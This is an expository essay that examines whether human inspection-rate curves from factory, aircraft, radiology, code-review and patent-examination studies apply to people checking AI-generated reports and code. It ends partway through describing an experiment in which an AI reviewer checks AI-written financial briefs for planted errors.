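# Whether human inspection-rate curves transfer to checking AI-generated output

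## What an inspection-rate curve measures and what it would mean for one to transfer

Inspection means checking finished work for errors before anyone relies on it. Factory inspectors look over castings and bearings, airport screeners study X-ray images of bags, proofreaders read text, and programmers read each other's code. An inspection-rate curve plots the share of errors they catch against how fast they work. Research on inspectors goes back to the early twentieth century, according to *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017), and most of it concerns manufactured objects.

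People now also inspect reports, summaries and code written by AI systems. If the older curves held for this work, an organisation could look up how fast its staff can go before their checks become worthless. Whether the curves hold depends on what they measure and which part of them one expects to carry over.

### Pace and accuracy

The inspection rate is how much a checker gets through per unit of time. *Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (1993), a progress report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines speed as the reciprocal of the time an inspector takes over one item, so a rate can be converted into a time per item. A programmer who reviews 200 lines of code an hour spends an average of 3,600 ÷ 200 = 18 seconds on each line. At 400 lines an hour, the average is 9 seconds. But the programmer may spend one second on a closing bracket and two minutes on the condition of a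 loop, and only those two minutes help in finding an error in the loop.

Measuring a checker's accuracy requires both a detection probability and a false-alarm rate. When an item contains an error, the checker either rejects it (a hit) or lets it through (a miss). When an item is correct, the checker either accepts it or raises a false alarm, which here means rejecting the item or wrongly changing it. The detection probability is the chance that a checker catches an error, so a checker who rejects 40 of 50 faulty items has a detection probability of 80%. Detection probability alone is a poor measure of accuracy because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who rejected everything would detect every error.

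### Search and decision

Drury and Watson (2002), in *Good Practices in Visual Inspection*, a guide for aircraft inspectors, divide an inspection into five functions: preparing, getting access to the item, searching it, deciding about what the search finds, and responding. Search and decision produce most of the errors. Search succeeds if the checker looks at the faulty spot and notices something there, and decision succeeds if the checker then judges it to be wrong. A proofreader fails at search by skipping the line with "form" in place of "from", and at decision by considering a misused "effect" and leaving it alone. Both failures leave an escaped error, one still present after the check, so a count of misses does not distinguish between them.

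Direct observation can sometimes show whether an inspector missed a defect by failing to locate it or by misjudging it. Drury and Watson describe a study in which researchers analysed video of 11 inspectors looking for cracks around the rivets of aircraft panels. Inspectors who noticed something would stop scanning to tilt the flashlight, shift position or feel the rivet, so the researchers could distinguish cracks that were never located from those that were located but misjudged. Search succeeded about 60% of the time, with little variation between inspectors, and failed searches explained most of the missed cracks. The method probably overstates search failures slightly, since it would count an inspector who glanced at a crack and dismissed it without moving as never having seen it.

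Extra time helps search far more than it helps decision. Drury and Watson give the example of an inspector judging whether a visible patch of corrosion is bad enough to report. Looking for longer than a second or two does not improve the judgement, but a ruler and a written standard do. Human-factors researchers describe search as resource-limited, meaning that more effort improves accuracy, and a judgement like the one about corrosion as data-limited, meaning that the checker already has all the information they can get by looking.

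### The standard curve

The usual formula for a detection curve comes from a simple picture of the eye at work. The eye rests on about three points a second, and at each one it can pick up an error only within a small area around the line of sight. Suppose these points fall at random over the item. Every glance then has the same small chance of finding the error, whatever the earlier glances covered, and the chance that the error is still unfound shrinks by the same factor each time. That is exponential decay. Allowing for errors that the checker would never catch, the share caught is

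detection = ceiling × (1 − e^(−t/κ))

where t is the time per item and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The search time constant κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find an error that is present and findable, so it is small when errors are easy to find. The detection ceiling is the share of errors a checker would catch with unlimited time.

Drury and Watson also define κ as the duration of one glance multiplied by the area to search, divided by the product of the area one glance covers and the chance of noticing an error inside it. If a glance lasts a third of a second and covers one fifteenth of the item, and the checker has an even chance of noticing an error there, κ is ⅓ × 15 ÷ ½ = 10 seconds. Telling the checker that half of the item needs no inspection would reduce κ to 5 seconds.

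With κ at 10 seconds, the formula gives these values for a ceiling of 1, where every error is catchable in the end, and for a ceiling of 0.8:

| Time per item | Items per hour | Caught, ceiling 1 | Caught, ceiling 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 720 | 39% | 31% |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 63% | 51% |
| 20 seconds | 180 | 86% | 69% |
| 40 seconds | 90 | 98% | 79% |

Returns diminish quickly. With a ceiling of 1, a checker finds 63 of every 100 errors in the first ten seconds and only 23 more in the next ten. With a ceiling of 0.8, the checker misses a fifth of the errors, however long they look.

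Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, attribute the rising part of the curve to search and the flat part to decision. They fitted a model of this kind to data from airport screeners examining X-ray images of bags, separately for hits and false alarms, and it matched both well. The split is a convenient approximation, because a failure of search can also lower the flat part. For example, a checker who never opens an appendix will miss every error in it at any pace.

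One complication that will matter for AI output is start-up time, the minutes a checker needs to understand an item before they can find any errors in it. In steel-bar data that Drury and Watson reproduce, the curve leaves zero only after 1.33 minutes and then climbs with a κ of 1.45 minutes. By that fit, an inspector catches about 37% of defects in two minutes and 84% in four. Doubling the time more than doubles the share of defects caught, which cannot happen if the curve starts rising at time zero. Diminishing returns set in only once the search is under way, and a checker in a hurry may stop before then.

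The other complication is that people do not search entirely at random. If a checker worked through an item in strict order and never looked at the same place twice, coverage would rise in a straight line until the whole item had been checked. Human search lies somewhere between this pattern and random search. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) applies the exponential formula, including κ, to a worker checking an AI-written draft, and traces the formula to the search theory of Koopman (1946). Lijo's only trial of the curve used an AI reviewer, not people. Each draft contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up one figure at a time in the original filings. An exponential curve fitted the results somewhat better than a straight line, but a short list can be checked completely, and nine look-ups caught every planted error (an error inserted on purpose so that misses can be counted).

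### Why slower checking can raise false alarms

A slower check often produces more false alarms. The only possible error in pure search is a miss. False alarms come from decisions about what the search finds, and a longer search leads to more of these decisions. According to Drury and Watson, an inspector who looks longer finds more oddities, some of them harmless, so false alarms rise even if the inspector misjudges a constant share of the harmless ones.

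Suppose a correct item contains three harmless oddities, each with a κ of 10 seconds, and the checker wrongly condemns one in ten of those noticed. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 11% at 5 seconds an item and about 24% at 20 seconds. Detection rises from 39% to 86% over the same interval, so the extra time may well be worthwhile, but it spoils more good work as well as adding to wages. A study that reports only hits and leaves out false alarms will overstate the benefit of slowing down.

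### How often inspectors err

See and colleagues put the usual error rate of human inspectors at 20% to 30%. The best rate they cite, about one in a thousand, applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Misses are much more common than false alarms. The figures come from reviews and handbooks of the 1970s and 1980s, so they describe classic industrial inspection.

Human error rates are a useful reminder that human checks don't catch everything, but they can't be plotted on an inspection-rate curve because they come without a time per item. Suppose an inspector misses 25% of defects. If the ceiling is 1, the inspector is spending about 1.4 times κ on each item, and doubling that time would cut the misses to about 6%. If the ceiling is 0.75 and the inspector is already working slowly, doubling the time would achieve almost nothing. The error rate is the same in both cases, so it can't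 show whether more time is the right remedy.

### Four things that could transfer

Whether inspection curves transfer to AI output is at least four questions, because a curve's numbers, shape, mechanism or direction might each carry over without the others.

A specific number has the most demanding conditions for transfer. A rule such as "no more than 200 lines an hour" transfers only if κ, the ceiling and any start-up time are all about the same in the new task, and if each line contains about as much to check. There is little reason to expect all of these to match even between traditional inspection tasks. Drury and Watson warn that time spent on activities other than searching differs appreciably from task to task, and the FAA report notes that skill at spotting one kind of defect against one background may be unrelated to skill at spotting another kind against a different background.

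The shape of the curve could transfer even if its numerical values do not. Detection would still rise with inspection time, with diminishing gains, towards a ceiling, but researchers would have to measure κ and the ceiling again. Testing this requires observations at several different paces, because almost any curve can fit two points.

A mechanism is a claim about causes, in this case that checkers of AI output first search and then decide, and fail at one or the other. If that is right, marking the passages most likely to be wrong should shorten the search, and putting the source document next to the draft should help the decision. The videos of the rivet inspectors are better evidence for this mechanism than any well-fitting curve, which is only weak evidence because many processes level off with time.

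The least demanding form of transfer requires only that the direction of the curve stays the same, so that faster checking is less accurate. Drury (1994), in *The speed-accuracy trade-off in industry*, expects speed and accuracy to be inversely related in resource-limited tasks, but observes that changes which improve quality can also raise throughput. Both can be true because a checker who hurries moves down the same curve, whereas better tools or training put the checker on a higher one. Ghylin and colleagues found that screeners who had completed a computer-based training course averaged 5.7 seconds on the bombs they caught, against 9.1 seconds for the untrained, and were also much better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. Someone who compared fast screeners with slow ones without accounting for training might have concluded that speed improves accuracy. Testing the direction requires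 changing the pace of the same people with the same tools.

The main views about checking AI output dispute different items on this list. Those who think the curves carry over with new parameters claim that the shape and the mechanism stay the same, though every number could change. Those who think reviewers can't reliably judge AI errors can accept that search works as before, but argue that the ceiling is so low that time hardly matters. Those who think reviewers set their own depth doubt that ordinary working data can show the direction at all, because reviewers choose their own pace.

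Four features are supposed to set AI output apart. First, its errors can be rare. The AI model that drafted Lijo's briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them, and whether people keep finding errors that rare is a separate question. Second, the errors are plausible, and they appear among so many other plausible claims that reviewers may be able to inspect only a small subset, as *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) observes. Third, the errors carry few cues, such as a clumsy sentence or a scratch on metal, and this lack of cues should lengthen κ. Fourth, there is often no ground truth, or agreed right answer, which makes even the detection probability hard to measure.

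## Detection curves measured on parts, images, text and code

Factories have a practical reason to measure how pace affects inspection accuracy, since they must set belt speeds and decide how many inspectors to use. In *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973), Drury described seven studies of this effect and found similar results across products. Theoretical models of inspection only partly explained the results. The agreement across products is a reason to expect detection curves to share a common shape, though all seven tasks were industrial.

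The speed at which inspection becomes too fast depends on how much there is to look at. In *Strategies for Improving Visual Inspection Performance*, Purswell and Hoag report a 1973 experiment they ran with Cochran on items moving past an inspector. They varied the lighting, the contrast between defect and background, the viewing time, the speed at which the item crossed the field of view, and how quickly the viewing angle changed. Lighting and contrast had the largest effects. Performance was significantly worse with a viewing time of 0.25 seconds, but not with 0.5 seconds.

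At half a second per item, an inspector checks 7,200 items an hour. People make about three glances a second, so the inspector has time for one or two per item, which was presumably enough for something so simple. We can therefore infer little from the threshold about checking a page of text, where one or two glances take in a few words.

Detection can also fall while the pace stays the same. Purswell and Hoag give an example, based on factory data, of an inspector who checks 12 parts a minute. Detection is 85% in the first half hour after a break and 60% after that. A five-minute break every half hour would cut the day's inspection time from 450 minutes to 395, but the inspector would get through 16.2 lots a shift instead of 14.5, because lower detection requires larger samples. A detection curve measured in short sessions will therefore overstate detection over a full day at the same pace.

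### Twelve inspectors and a Boeing 737

Aircraft inspection is closer to checking a long document, because a job can take hours and the inspector decides when to stop. In early 1995, twelve working inspectors from four airlines each spent two days inspecting a retired Boeing 737 and a set of metal panels. The researchers asked them to take as long as they normally would. The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) gives their times and results.

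The panels held 117 cracks long enough to be visible, all of known length, and 382 sites without a crack. The inspectors took between 15 and 95 minutes. These are the results for six of them, from fastest to slowest:

| Inspector | Minutes | Cracks found (of 117) | False alarms (of 382) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 37 | 6 |
| 7 | 30 | 69 | 2 |
| 6 | 40 | 73 | 40 |
| 9 | 55 | 77 | 29 |
| 2 | 60 | 22 | 3 |
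| 5 | 95 | 57 | 4 |

Slower inspectors did not find more cracks. Inspector 7 found more than inspector 5 in a third of the time, and raised fewer false alarms. Across all twelve inspectors, the correlation between minutes spent and cracks found works out at about −0.07. Without inspector 3, who mostly marked cracked rivets instead of individual cracks, it is about 0.14. The FAA measured performance differently, by the crack length that each inspector would detect 90% of the time, and also concluded that time was "not a good predictor".

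Part of the explanation is that inspectors failed in different ways. On video, inspector 2 located about half of the cracks, much like the others, but then dismissed more than half of those as harmless, and more searching would not have prevented those errors. The same inspector did well on the aircraft itself, so the FAA suspects that the cracks in the panels did not look the way this person expected.

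The result was slightly different for a task on the aircraft, in which eleven of the inspectors checked 98 brackets called tie-clips. According to an eddy-current test, which finds cracks electrically, 24 of the clips were cracked. The inspectors spent 50 to 115 minutes on the area and found 12 to 21 of the cracked clips. Those who took longer tended to find more, but the rank correlation of 0.44 could easily be due to chance. The number found correlated much more strongly, at 0.77, with an inspector's average time over all the tasks.

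Oddly, time spent on other jobs predicted success better than time spent on this one, and the FAA could only guess why. One possibility is that rounding to the nearest five minutes made the times for single tasks imprecise. Another is that the three best performers were slow overall but average on this task, and had inspected 737s more recently than anyone else. The correlation may therefore reflect familiarity with the aircraft or a deliberate way of working more than time spent inspecting tie-clips.

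Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of pace. The FAA calculated that a second group of twelve would be statistically distinguishable from the first only if its typical crack length for 90% detection were at least 27% smaller or 37% larger. A companion experiment gave 24 aircraft technicians a fixed ten minutes for each set of four panels. Detection still varied significantly from person to person, and qualified inspectors found 53% of the cracked rivets, compared with 44% for the others. Because inspectors vary so much at a single pace, the practical way to see the effect of time is to compare each inspector's results at different speeds.

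### Forced speed on scans, and the gap for text

Keen (2015) reports in *The tradeoff dilemma* that Sokolovskaya and colleagues made that comparison with five radiologists. The researchers first measured how long each radiologist normally took to read a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis, which averaged 10 minutes and 9 seconds. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty in half the time. An experienced radiologist reviewed the reports for mistakes.

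Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans at normal speed to 16 in 60 at double speed, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Four of the five radiologists had more major misses when rushed. Five of the 16 misses at double speed were in the simplest category of scan, so the extra misses were not limited to subtle findings in complicated patients.

The researchers set the pace and the same people read at both speeds, so this is good evidence about the direction of the effect, but two speeds provide little evidence about the shape of the curve. The results are also counts of misses per scan, and converting them to a detection probability would require knowing how many abnormalities the scans contained. The only reference was the opinion of another radiologist, who could have missed the same abnormalities. The radiologists were working at a speed they weren't used to, so some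 of the effect might fade with practice.

A comparable experiment on proofreading is hard to find. The nearest measured effect comes from long tasks that demand concentration. *Speed, Accuracy and Power of Attention in Prolonged Work Tasks* describes an experiment by van Breukelen in which people told to work faster did so and made more errors. In a second experiment, by Jansen, people told to work more accurately mainly paid closer attention, without the expected drop in errors. These were people's own mistakes in doing a task, whereas a proofreader has to notice mistakes in someone else's text, so the first result supports a speed effect in proofreading only by analogy. The second suggests that asking a checker to be careful may have little effect on how many errors they miss.

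### Where the lines-per-hour rules come from

Programmers have the most explicit limits on review speed of any group of checkers. One common limit is 200 lines an hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) tested it in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, using two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own designs and code and log their time and defects at every stage.

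Kemerer and Paulk measured defect removal effectiveness, the share of existing defects that a review removes. Researchers can calculate it only after compiling and testing, because the total includes defects found at those stages. Review rate had a significant effect even after Kemerer and Paulk controlled for developer ability and other features of the process. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower caught nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

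This is the best support for a speed effect in code, because the outcome is a share of defects and the analysis accounts for some of the differences between people. But the recommended speed is hardly safe if it can leave nearly half of the code defects in place. The developers were also checking their own work, so they already knew what each program was meant to do and needed little of the initial time that someone new to the code would have spent understanding it.

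The rule is older than this test, and it is less clear who first chose 200. Advice about minimum reviewing times goes back at least to a 1981 IBM report by Buck, which *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) cites and disputes. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) shows how an organisation could arrive at such a limit. Its model, fitted to several hundred inspections and the results of later testing, relates inspection effort to effectiveness, and managers used it to recommend preparation effort and lines per hour. A limit found this way is specific to the code, staff and testing used to fit the model.

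Paulk (2005) observed in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* that an organisation may hold its reviews consistently and still run them faster than recommended.

McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, gives an actual formula for the share of defects caught:

share caught = 1 − 0.00075 × lines per hour

The rate here is how fast reviewers prepare, in lines per hour of labour. McCann's linear formula gives 85% at 200 lines an hour, 70% at 400 and 25% at 1,000, and reaches zero at about 1,330. An exponential curve with a ceiling of 100% that also passed through 85% at 200 lines an hour would give 98% at 100, where McCann's formula gives 92.5%, and 61% at 400, where it gives 70%. The two curves differ by several percentage points in the range where most reviewers work, so a team that chose the wrong one would misjudge how much it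 gains by slowing down.

The formula has other weaknesses. McCann published simulated data that imitate a confidential project at the defence company Lockheed Martin, and the statistical test in the article implies that the line rests on only eight or nine points. "All defects" means those found by either the inspection or later testing, so defects that both missed aren't counted. The formula also starts from 100%, which assumes a detection ceiling of 1, so it can't show whether a reviewer would miss some defects however slowly they worked. McCann warns that a curve would fit better than a straight line near either end.

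McCann then calculates the inspection speed that minimizes total work, 91 lines an hour. That speed depends on how much work defects take to fix as well as on how well reviewers find them. It assumes that a defect takes 20 hours of work if testing finds it and 4 hours if the inspection does. If a defect found in testing took 40 hours, the same formula would give 61 lines an hour, and at 8 hours it would give 183. Two companies with equally good reviewers could therefore both be right to set very different limits.

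### Defects per line and defects caught

In the largest of the code studies, 50 developers at the networking company Cisco reviewed every change to a conferencing product over ten months ending in May 2006, using software from the vendor SmartBear. SmartBear's own summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* on AgileConnection, reports 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. The study did not measure the share of defects caught.

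Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* reports that the defect records in the software were too unreliable to use, so the analysts read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. AgileConnection also describes a sample of 300, but says it came from reviews in which the author had annotated the code. The analysts counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review. Reviews found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, and 61% of reviews found none.

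The figure that supports a speed limit is that 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had a below-average defect density. This is weak evidence because roughly 68% of all reviews were also below average, assuming that the figures describe the same sample. The 61% of reviews that found nothing were below average whatever their speed. The densities of the rest ranged evenly from 10 to 130 defects per 1,000 lines, which would put about another 7% of all reviews below the average of 32.

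A deeper problem is that speed and defect density are both calculated from lines of code. Speed is lines divided by hours, and density is defects found divided by lines. Suppose reviewers find 15 defects an hour, about the rate SmartBear tells teams to expect, however fast they go. They will record 150 defects per 1,000 lines at 100 lines an hour, 75 at 200, and only 15 at 1,000. The curve falls steeply even though only the number of lines reviewed per hour has changed. It crosses the study's average of 32 at about 470 lines an hour, very near the 450 at which SmartBear saw density drop.

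Conley quotes the SmartBear study's conclusion that the number of defects found per hour was constant across reviews "regardless of external factors", with fewer than 20 defects an hour in 94% of reviews. Conley found this strange, since one would expect the rate to depend on the reviewer and the quality of the code.

A falling density may or may not mean that fast reviewers miss more. It depends on how many defects the code contained. AgileConnection tells readers to expect at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code. Suppose that a team reads new code at 300 lines an hour and other code at 600, and finds 12 defects an hour in both:

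| | At 300 lines an hour | At 600 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found per hour | 12 | 12 |
| Defects found per 1,000 lines | 40 | 20 |
| Share caught if all the code holds 50 per 1,000 lines | 80% | 40% |
| Share caught if the code read faster holds only 25 | 80% | 80% |

A density study records only the first two rows. In the third row, doubling the speed halves the share of defects caught. In the fourth, the reviewers skim the cleaner code without catching a smaller share of its defects.

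Finding defects at a constant hourly rate does not show that haste is harmless, either. The exponential curve starts out almost straight, so reviewers who all read far faster than the search time constant allows would also find about the same number of defects every hour. Telling these cases apart requires a count of the defects that reviewers missed. Kemerer and Paulk counted them, and McCann counted those that came to light later, but the Cisco analysts did not count missed defects.

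The same gap left another of SmartBear's results open to argument. In about 15% of reviews, the author had annotated the code for the reviewers beforehand, and these reviews found hardly any defects. These authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have made the reviewers too ready to agree. SmartBear preferred the first explanation because reviewers often disputed the notes or raised points about other parts of the code. Conley leaned towards the second. A count of the errors that reviewers missed would have helped a lot in deciding between them.

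SmartBear's one-hour limit on reviews does not follow from its limits of 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour, although AgileConnection reasons that it does. A programmer who takes two hours over 400 lines breaks neither limit, because a cap on speed sets only a minimum time for a review. The study also reported that reviews became less effective after about an hour, and detection by Purswell and Hoag's inspector fell too. These findings are a better reason to stop.

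### What self-chosen speed hides

Letting reviewers choose their own speed would create another difficulty, even in a study that measured the share of defects caught. Porter and colleagues provide the fullest record of this problem. They followed 88 code inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where professional developers were building a compiler. The researchers assigned reviewers and procedures at random, varying the team size, the number of inspection sessions, and whether the code's author repaired defects between sessions.

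In the researchers' analysis, the procedures account for only about 2% of the variation in the number of defects found. The size of the piece of code, its function within the compiler and the presence of two particular reviewers account for about 46%. Two pairs of reviewers inspecting the same piece of code usually found nearly the same number of defects, which also suggests that much depended on the code.

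Porter and colleagues did not vary speed, so these results don't show that it is unimportant. Reviewers prepared for as long as they thought necessary. Those who spent more hours found somewhat more defects, but the correlation was only 0.26. The researchers deliberately left preparation time out of their model because long preparation can be a result of finding many defects as well as a cause.

The aircraft inspections give an estimate of how large this effect can be. The FAA found that each reported flaw added about 25 seconds to an inspector's time, roughly what it takes to stick on a marker and describe the flaw aloud. Inspectors reported an average of 24 flaws per task, so they spent about ten minutes of a typical task on reporting. An inspector who found twice as many flaws as another would have looked slower even if both had searched at the same pace.

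Difficulty can also have the opposite effect, making slower reading appear to cause misses. Suppose a radiologist spends 4 minutes on each easy scan, where the search time constant is 2 minutes, and 12 minutes on each hard scan, where it is 10 minutes. With a detection ceiling of 1, the radiologist catches 86% of the abnormalities in the easy scans and 70% in the hard ones. The scans read more slowly have the lower detection rate, even though halving the time would reduce detection to 63% on the easy scans and 45% on the hard ones.

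Radiology records show the kind of results this would produce. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes Lazic's retrospective study of routine work. CT scans whose reports contained a discrepancy had taken an average of 25.8 minutes to report, against 25.0 for comparison scans. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. With only 27 CT and 30 X-ray examinations, neither difference was distinguishable from chance. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports a study by Ivanovic and colleagues in which errors were associated with longer reading times and busier shifts.

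These findings address whether radiologists made fewer errors on the scans they chose to spend longer on, so they don't contradict the experiment on forced speed. Skill also complicates the link between speed and accuracy, since an expert can be both faster and more accurate, as inspector 7 was. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes a long-running dispute on this point and notes that many of the published studies rely on a few radiologists and a limited number of cases. The experiment in which five radiologists read at double speed is open to the same objection.

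There is fairly solid evidence that pushing a given person to work faster reduces their accuracy, but much weaker evidence about how much. The studies that assigned the pace, none of which involved code, found that rushing made people less accurate. When people chose their own pace, slower work went with better detection in some studies, made no clear difference in others, and went with more errors in the study by Ivanovic and colleagues.

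Errors were also common in every study where researchers could count them. About a quarter of the tie-clips were cracked, whereas errors in AI output can be very rare, as in Lijo's trial. The table compares the main studies of checking. A dash means the prevalence is unknown.

| Study | Domain and type of error | Error prevalence before the check | How truth was known | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
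| Purswell and Hoag | Moving items, visible defects | — | Experimenters set the defects | Assigned |
| FAA, panels | Aircraft panels, cracks at rivets | 117 cracks, 382 sound sites | Cracks of known length | Chosen |
| FAA, tie-clips | Aircraft brackets, cracks | 24 of 98 | Eddy-current test | Chosen |
| Keen | CT scans, missed or misread findings | — | A reviewing radiologist | Assigned |
| Kemerer and Paulk | Program designs and code, defects | — | Review plus defects found later | Chosen |
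| Conley | Code changes, anything altered because of the review | — | Review discussions, with no count of misses | Chosen |
| McCann | Code defects, simulated from a real project | 40 per 1,000 lines | Inspection plus later testing | Chosen |
| Porter and colleagues | Compiler code, defects that affect how it runs | — | Authors' repair records, with no count of misses | Chosen |

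## The view that the curves carry over with new parameters

On this view, the exponential curve for inspecting factory parts also applies to checking AI output, and only the search time constant and the detection ceiling need new values. A checker has to find a faulty passage before judging it, whoever or whatever wrote the report, so extra time brings diminishing returns in both cases. Multiplying the share of errors missed by the error prevalence then gives how many errors go undetected.

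In an invented example, a checker spends six minutes on each document. In reports by junior staff, κ is 2 minutes, the ceiling is 0.9 and 20 reports in 100 contain an error. In reports by an AI model, the errors are harder to spot, so κ is 6 minutes and the ceiling is 0.7, but only 2 reports in 100 contain one. The checker catches 86% of the errors in the staff reports and 44% of those in the AI reports. Even so, about 2.9 errors escape per 100 staff reports and only 1.1 per 100 AI reports. If the view is right, researchers could measure the real values and put them into the same formula.

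### From submarines to airport baggage

The formula comes from hunting submarines. According to Richardson's *Search Theory*, the field began during the Second World War with Koopman and colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group. By the spring of 1942, the group had developed the ideas of sweep width, the width of the strip a moving searcher effectively covers, and sweep rate, the area covered per hour.

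An aircraft with a sweep rate of 500 square miles an hour, searching 2,000 square miles at random, has a κ of 2,000 ÷ 500 = 4 hours. If a submarine is there, the crew has a 63% chance of finding it in the first four hours. For an inspector, the item corresponds to the sea, and the small area around each glance corresponds to the strip the aircraft sweeps. The calculation doesn't depend on what the target is or how it got there, which is the main theoretical reason to expect the same calculation to work for AI output.

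The exponential form was an assumption, though. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (De Guenin, 1961) calls it fairly realistic for many military uses but says it has definite drawbacks in others. The paper also shows how to allocate search effort without it. Diminishing returns could therefore carry over to checking AI output even if the exact curve does not.

In *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975), Drury combined search and decision in one model. Inspectors of flat glass searched sheets for known faults and, in a separate task, looked straight at a small round dot and judged whether it was above or below the required standard. Drury used the results to set the model's parameters, and the model then predicted performance in the factory. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* (1978) presents laboratory and field evidence for the model.

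Researchers also tested the model in a new field, airport security. Drury, Ghylin and Holness (2006), in *Error analysis and threat magnitude for carry-on bag inspection*, reasoned that if findings from baggage screening resembled those from industrial inspection, much of the earlier research would apply directly. Drury, Ghylin and Schwaninger (2007), in *Large-scale validation of a security inspection model*, then compared the model with four existing data sets, covering 564 experienced screeners and 58 novices on two continents, and with a new experiment. The model held in all but one comparison. See and colleagues report that across 11 data sets, the correlation between model and data was above 0.8 in all but one case, for both hits and false alarms.

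Baggage screening is a useful precedent because bags differ from factory parts in some of the ways that AI output does. Ghylin and colleagues point out that real threats are very rare, keep changing in appearance, and may be deliberately hidden. Training made screeners faster at both the search and non-search parts of detecting a bomb, and the same formula still fitted, as it should if the curves carry over with new parameters. But half of the 40 bags in that test contained a bomb, so the test did not reproduce the rarity of real threats.

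The good fit is also less impressive than it sounds. Screeners decided when to answer, and Ghylin and colleagues fitted the curve to the cumulative share of bombs each screener had caught over time. A cumulative share always rises and then levels off.

The response times are also a little odd for a search. Someone who scans a bag in strict order will find a bomb halfway through on average, so clearing a safe bag should take about twice as long as catching a bomb. Untrained screeners averaged 10.0 seconds to clear a safe bag and 9.1 to catch a bomb. Ghylin and colleagues attribute the small difference to time spent on things other than searching. If that time was the same for both kinds of bag, these screeners spent only about one second in nine searching. The test also removed each image before a 14-second cut-off, which may have ended some long searches early. The fit is decent evidence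 that the curve's shape transfers, but much weaker evidence that search explains it.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

See and colleagues report Drury's argument that auditing is merely inspection applied to systems. That would extend the model to documents, where an error need not have a distinctive appearance. Patent examination is a good test of this idea. An examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious by searching earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and comparing them with the application. US law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who finds no grounds for rejection must grant it, even if they missed a valid objection.

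Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, took advantage of an unusual rule at the US Patent Office. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the hours an examiner gets per application by 10% to 15%. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours at grade GS-7 to 10.2 at GS-14. The study covers about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications, and compares examiners with themselves at different grades. These are the changes between GS-7 and GS-14, in percentage points:

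| Measure | Average | Change | Change, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 | +10.3 |
| Prior art in issued patents that the examiner supplied | 55% | −5.1 | −2.0 |
| Rejections that were for obviousness | 45% | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| US patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 44% | — | −7.0 |

The first row alone doesn't show that examiners missed more, because they would also grant more if they improved and stopped rejecting good applications. The last row makes such an improvement an unlikely explanation. The European and Japanese offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application, allowed a smaller share of the patents granted by higher-grade US examiners. The extra patents were therefore weaker than average, though that doesn't prove they were invalid. Obviousness rejections, which take the most time because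 the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources, fell more than other kinds.

Promotion changes other things besides time, including supervision, but the formal change in supervision comes only with the last two promotions, and grant rates rose at the earlier ones too. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually declined while examiners stayed at the same grade, so examiners growing lax with seniority is not a good explanation either.

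A second study, of drug patents, comes closer to isolating search. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, compared patents on active ingredients with patents on secondary features, such as a slow-release version of a known drug. Examiners can look up an active ingredient fairly easily because it has a definite chemical structure. A secondary feature requires a wider search and a harder judgement. After an examiner's promotion, the share of secondary patents that the European office also allowed was 9.7 percentage points lower, against an average of 86%. For active ingredients the drop was 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

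A detection curve would produce this pattern. Suppose a promotion cuts the time for an application from 20 hours to 17.5. Detection stays at about 99% if κ is 4 hours, but falls from 63% to 58% if κ is 20 hours. The difference in judgement could also explain the pattern, but two other results suggest that time to search mattered. The effect of promotion seemed weaker when the European office had acted first and the US examiner might therefore already have had its search report. After the Patent Office gave every examiner two extra hours per application in 2010, European approval of secondary patents rose, with no promotion involved.

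The quality of secondary patents recovered within about a year of each promotion. Examiners may have adapted to the faster pace, in which case κ depends partly on practice. A curve measured in the first weeks of a new job would then overstate how much speed reduces quality in the long run.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) extends the patent finding to the review of AI output, arguing that less time per item makes review more lenient and less reliable. The argument is theoretical, and the paper includes no measurements of reviewers. It does offer a reason why the parameters might change. Readers of AI text must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, whereas people reading a thermometer already know what kind of statement they are getting. This extra step would add to the start-up time on a detection curve.

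### AI reviewers checking AI drafts

Lijo's October 2026 experiment is a more direct test, although an AI model also did the checking. The drafts were briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies in the quarter ending 30 June 2026. Lijo took the correct figures from official filings made after the models' training data were collected, so the reviewer could not remember them. Each draft had either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period, another company's figure or transposed digits.

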